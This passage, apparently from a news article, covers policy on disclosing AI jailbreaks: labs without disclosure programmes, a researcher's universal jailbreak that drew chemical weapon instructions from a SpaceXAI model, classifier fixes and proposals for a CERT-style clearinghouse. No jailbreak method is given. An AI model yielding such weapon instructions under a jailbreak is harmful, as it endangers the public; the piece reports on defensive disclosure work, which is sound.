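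Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks poorly because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report gives each side some support, because the company had a new classifier in under three weeks, but the classifier produced more false alarms.

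The critics would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how long fixes take. It would be patterned on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would also reproduce each jailbreak and advise on the government's response. A government body could act faster on a threat to national security, but researchers might hesitate to report to an intelligence agency.

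In July 2026, a coalition of university researchers introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers do not have to take part.
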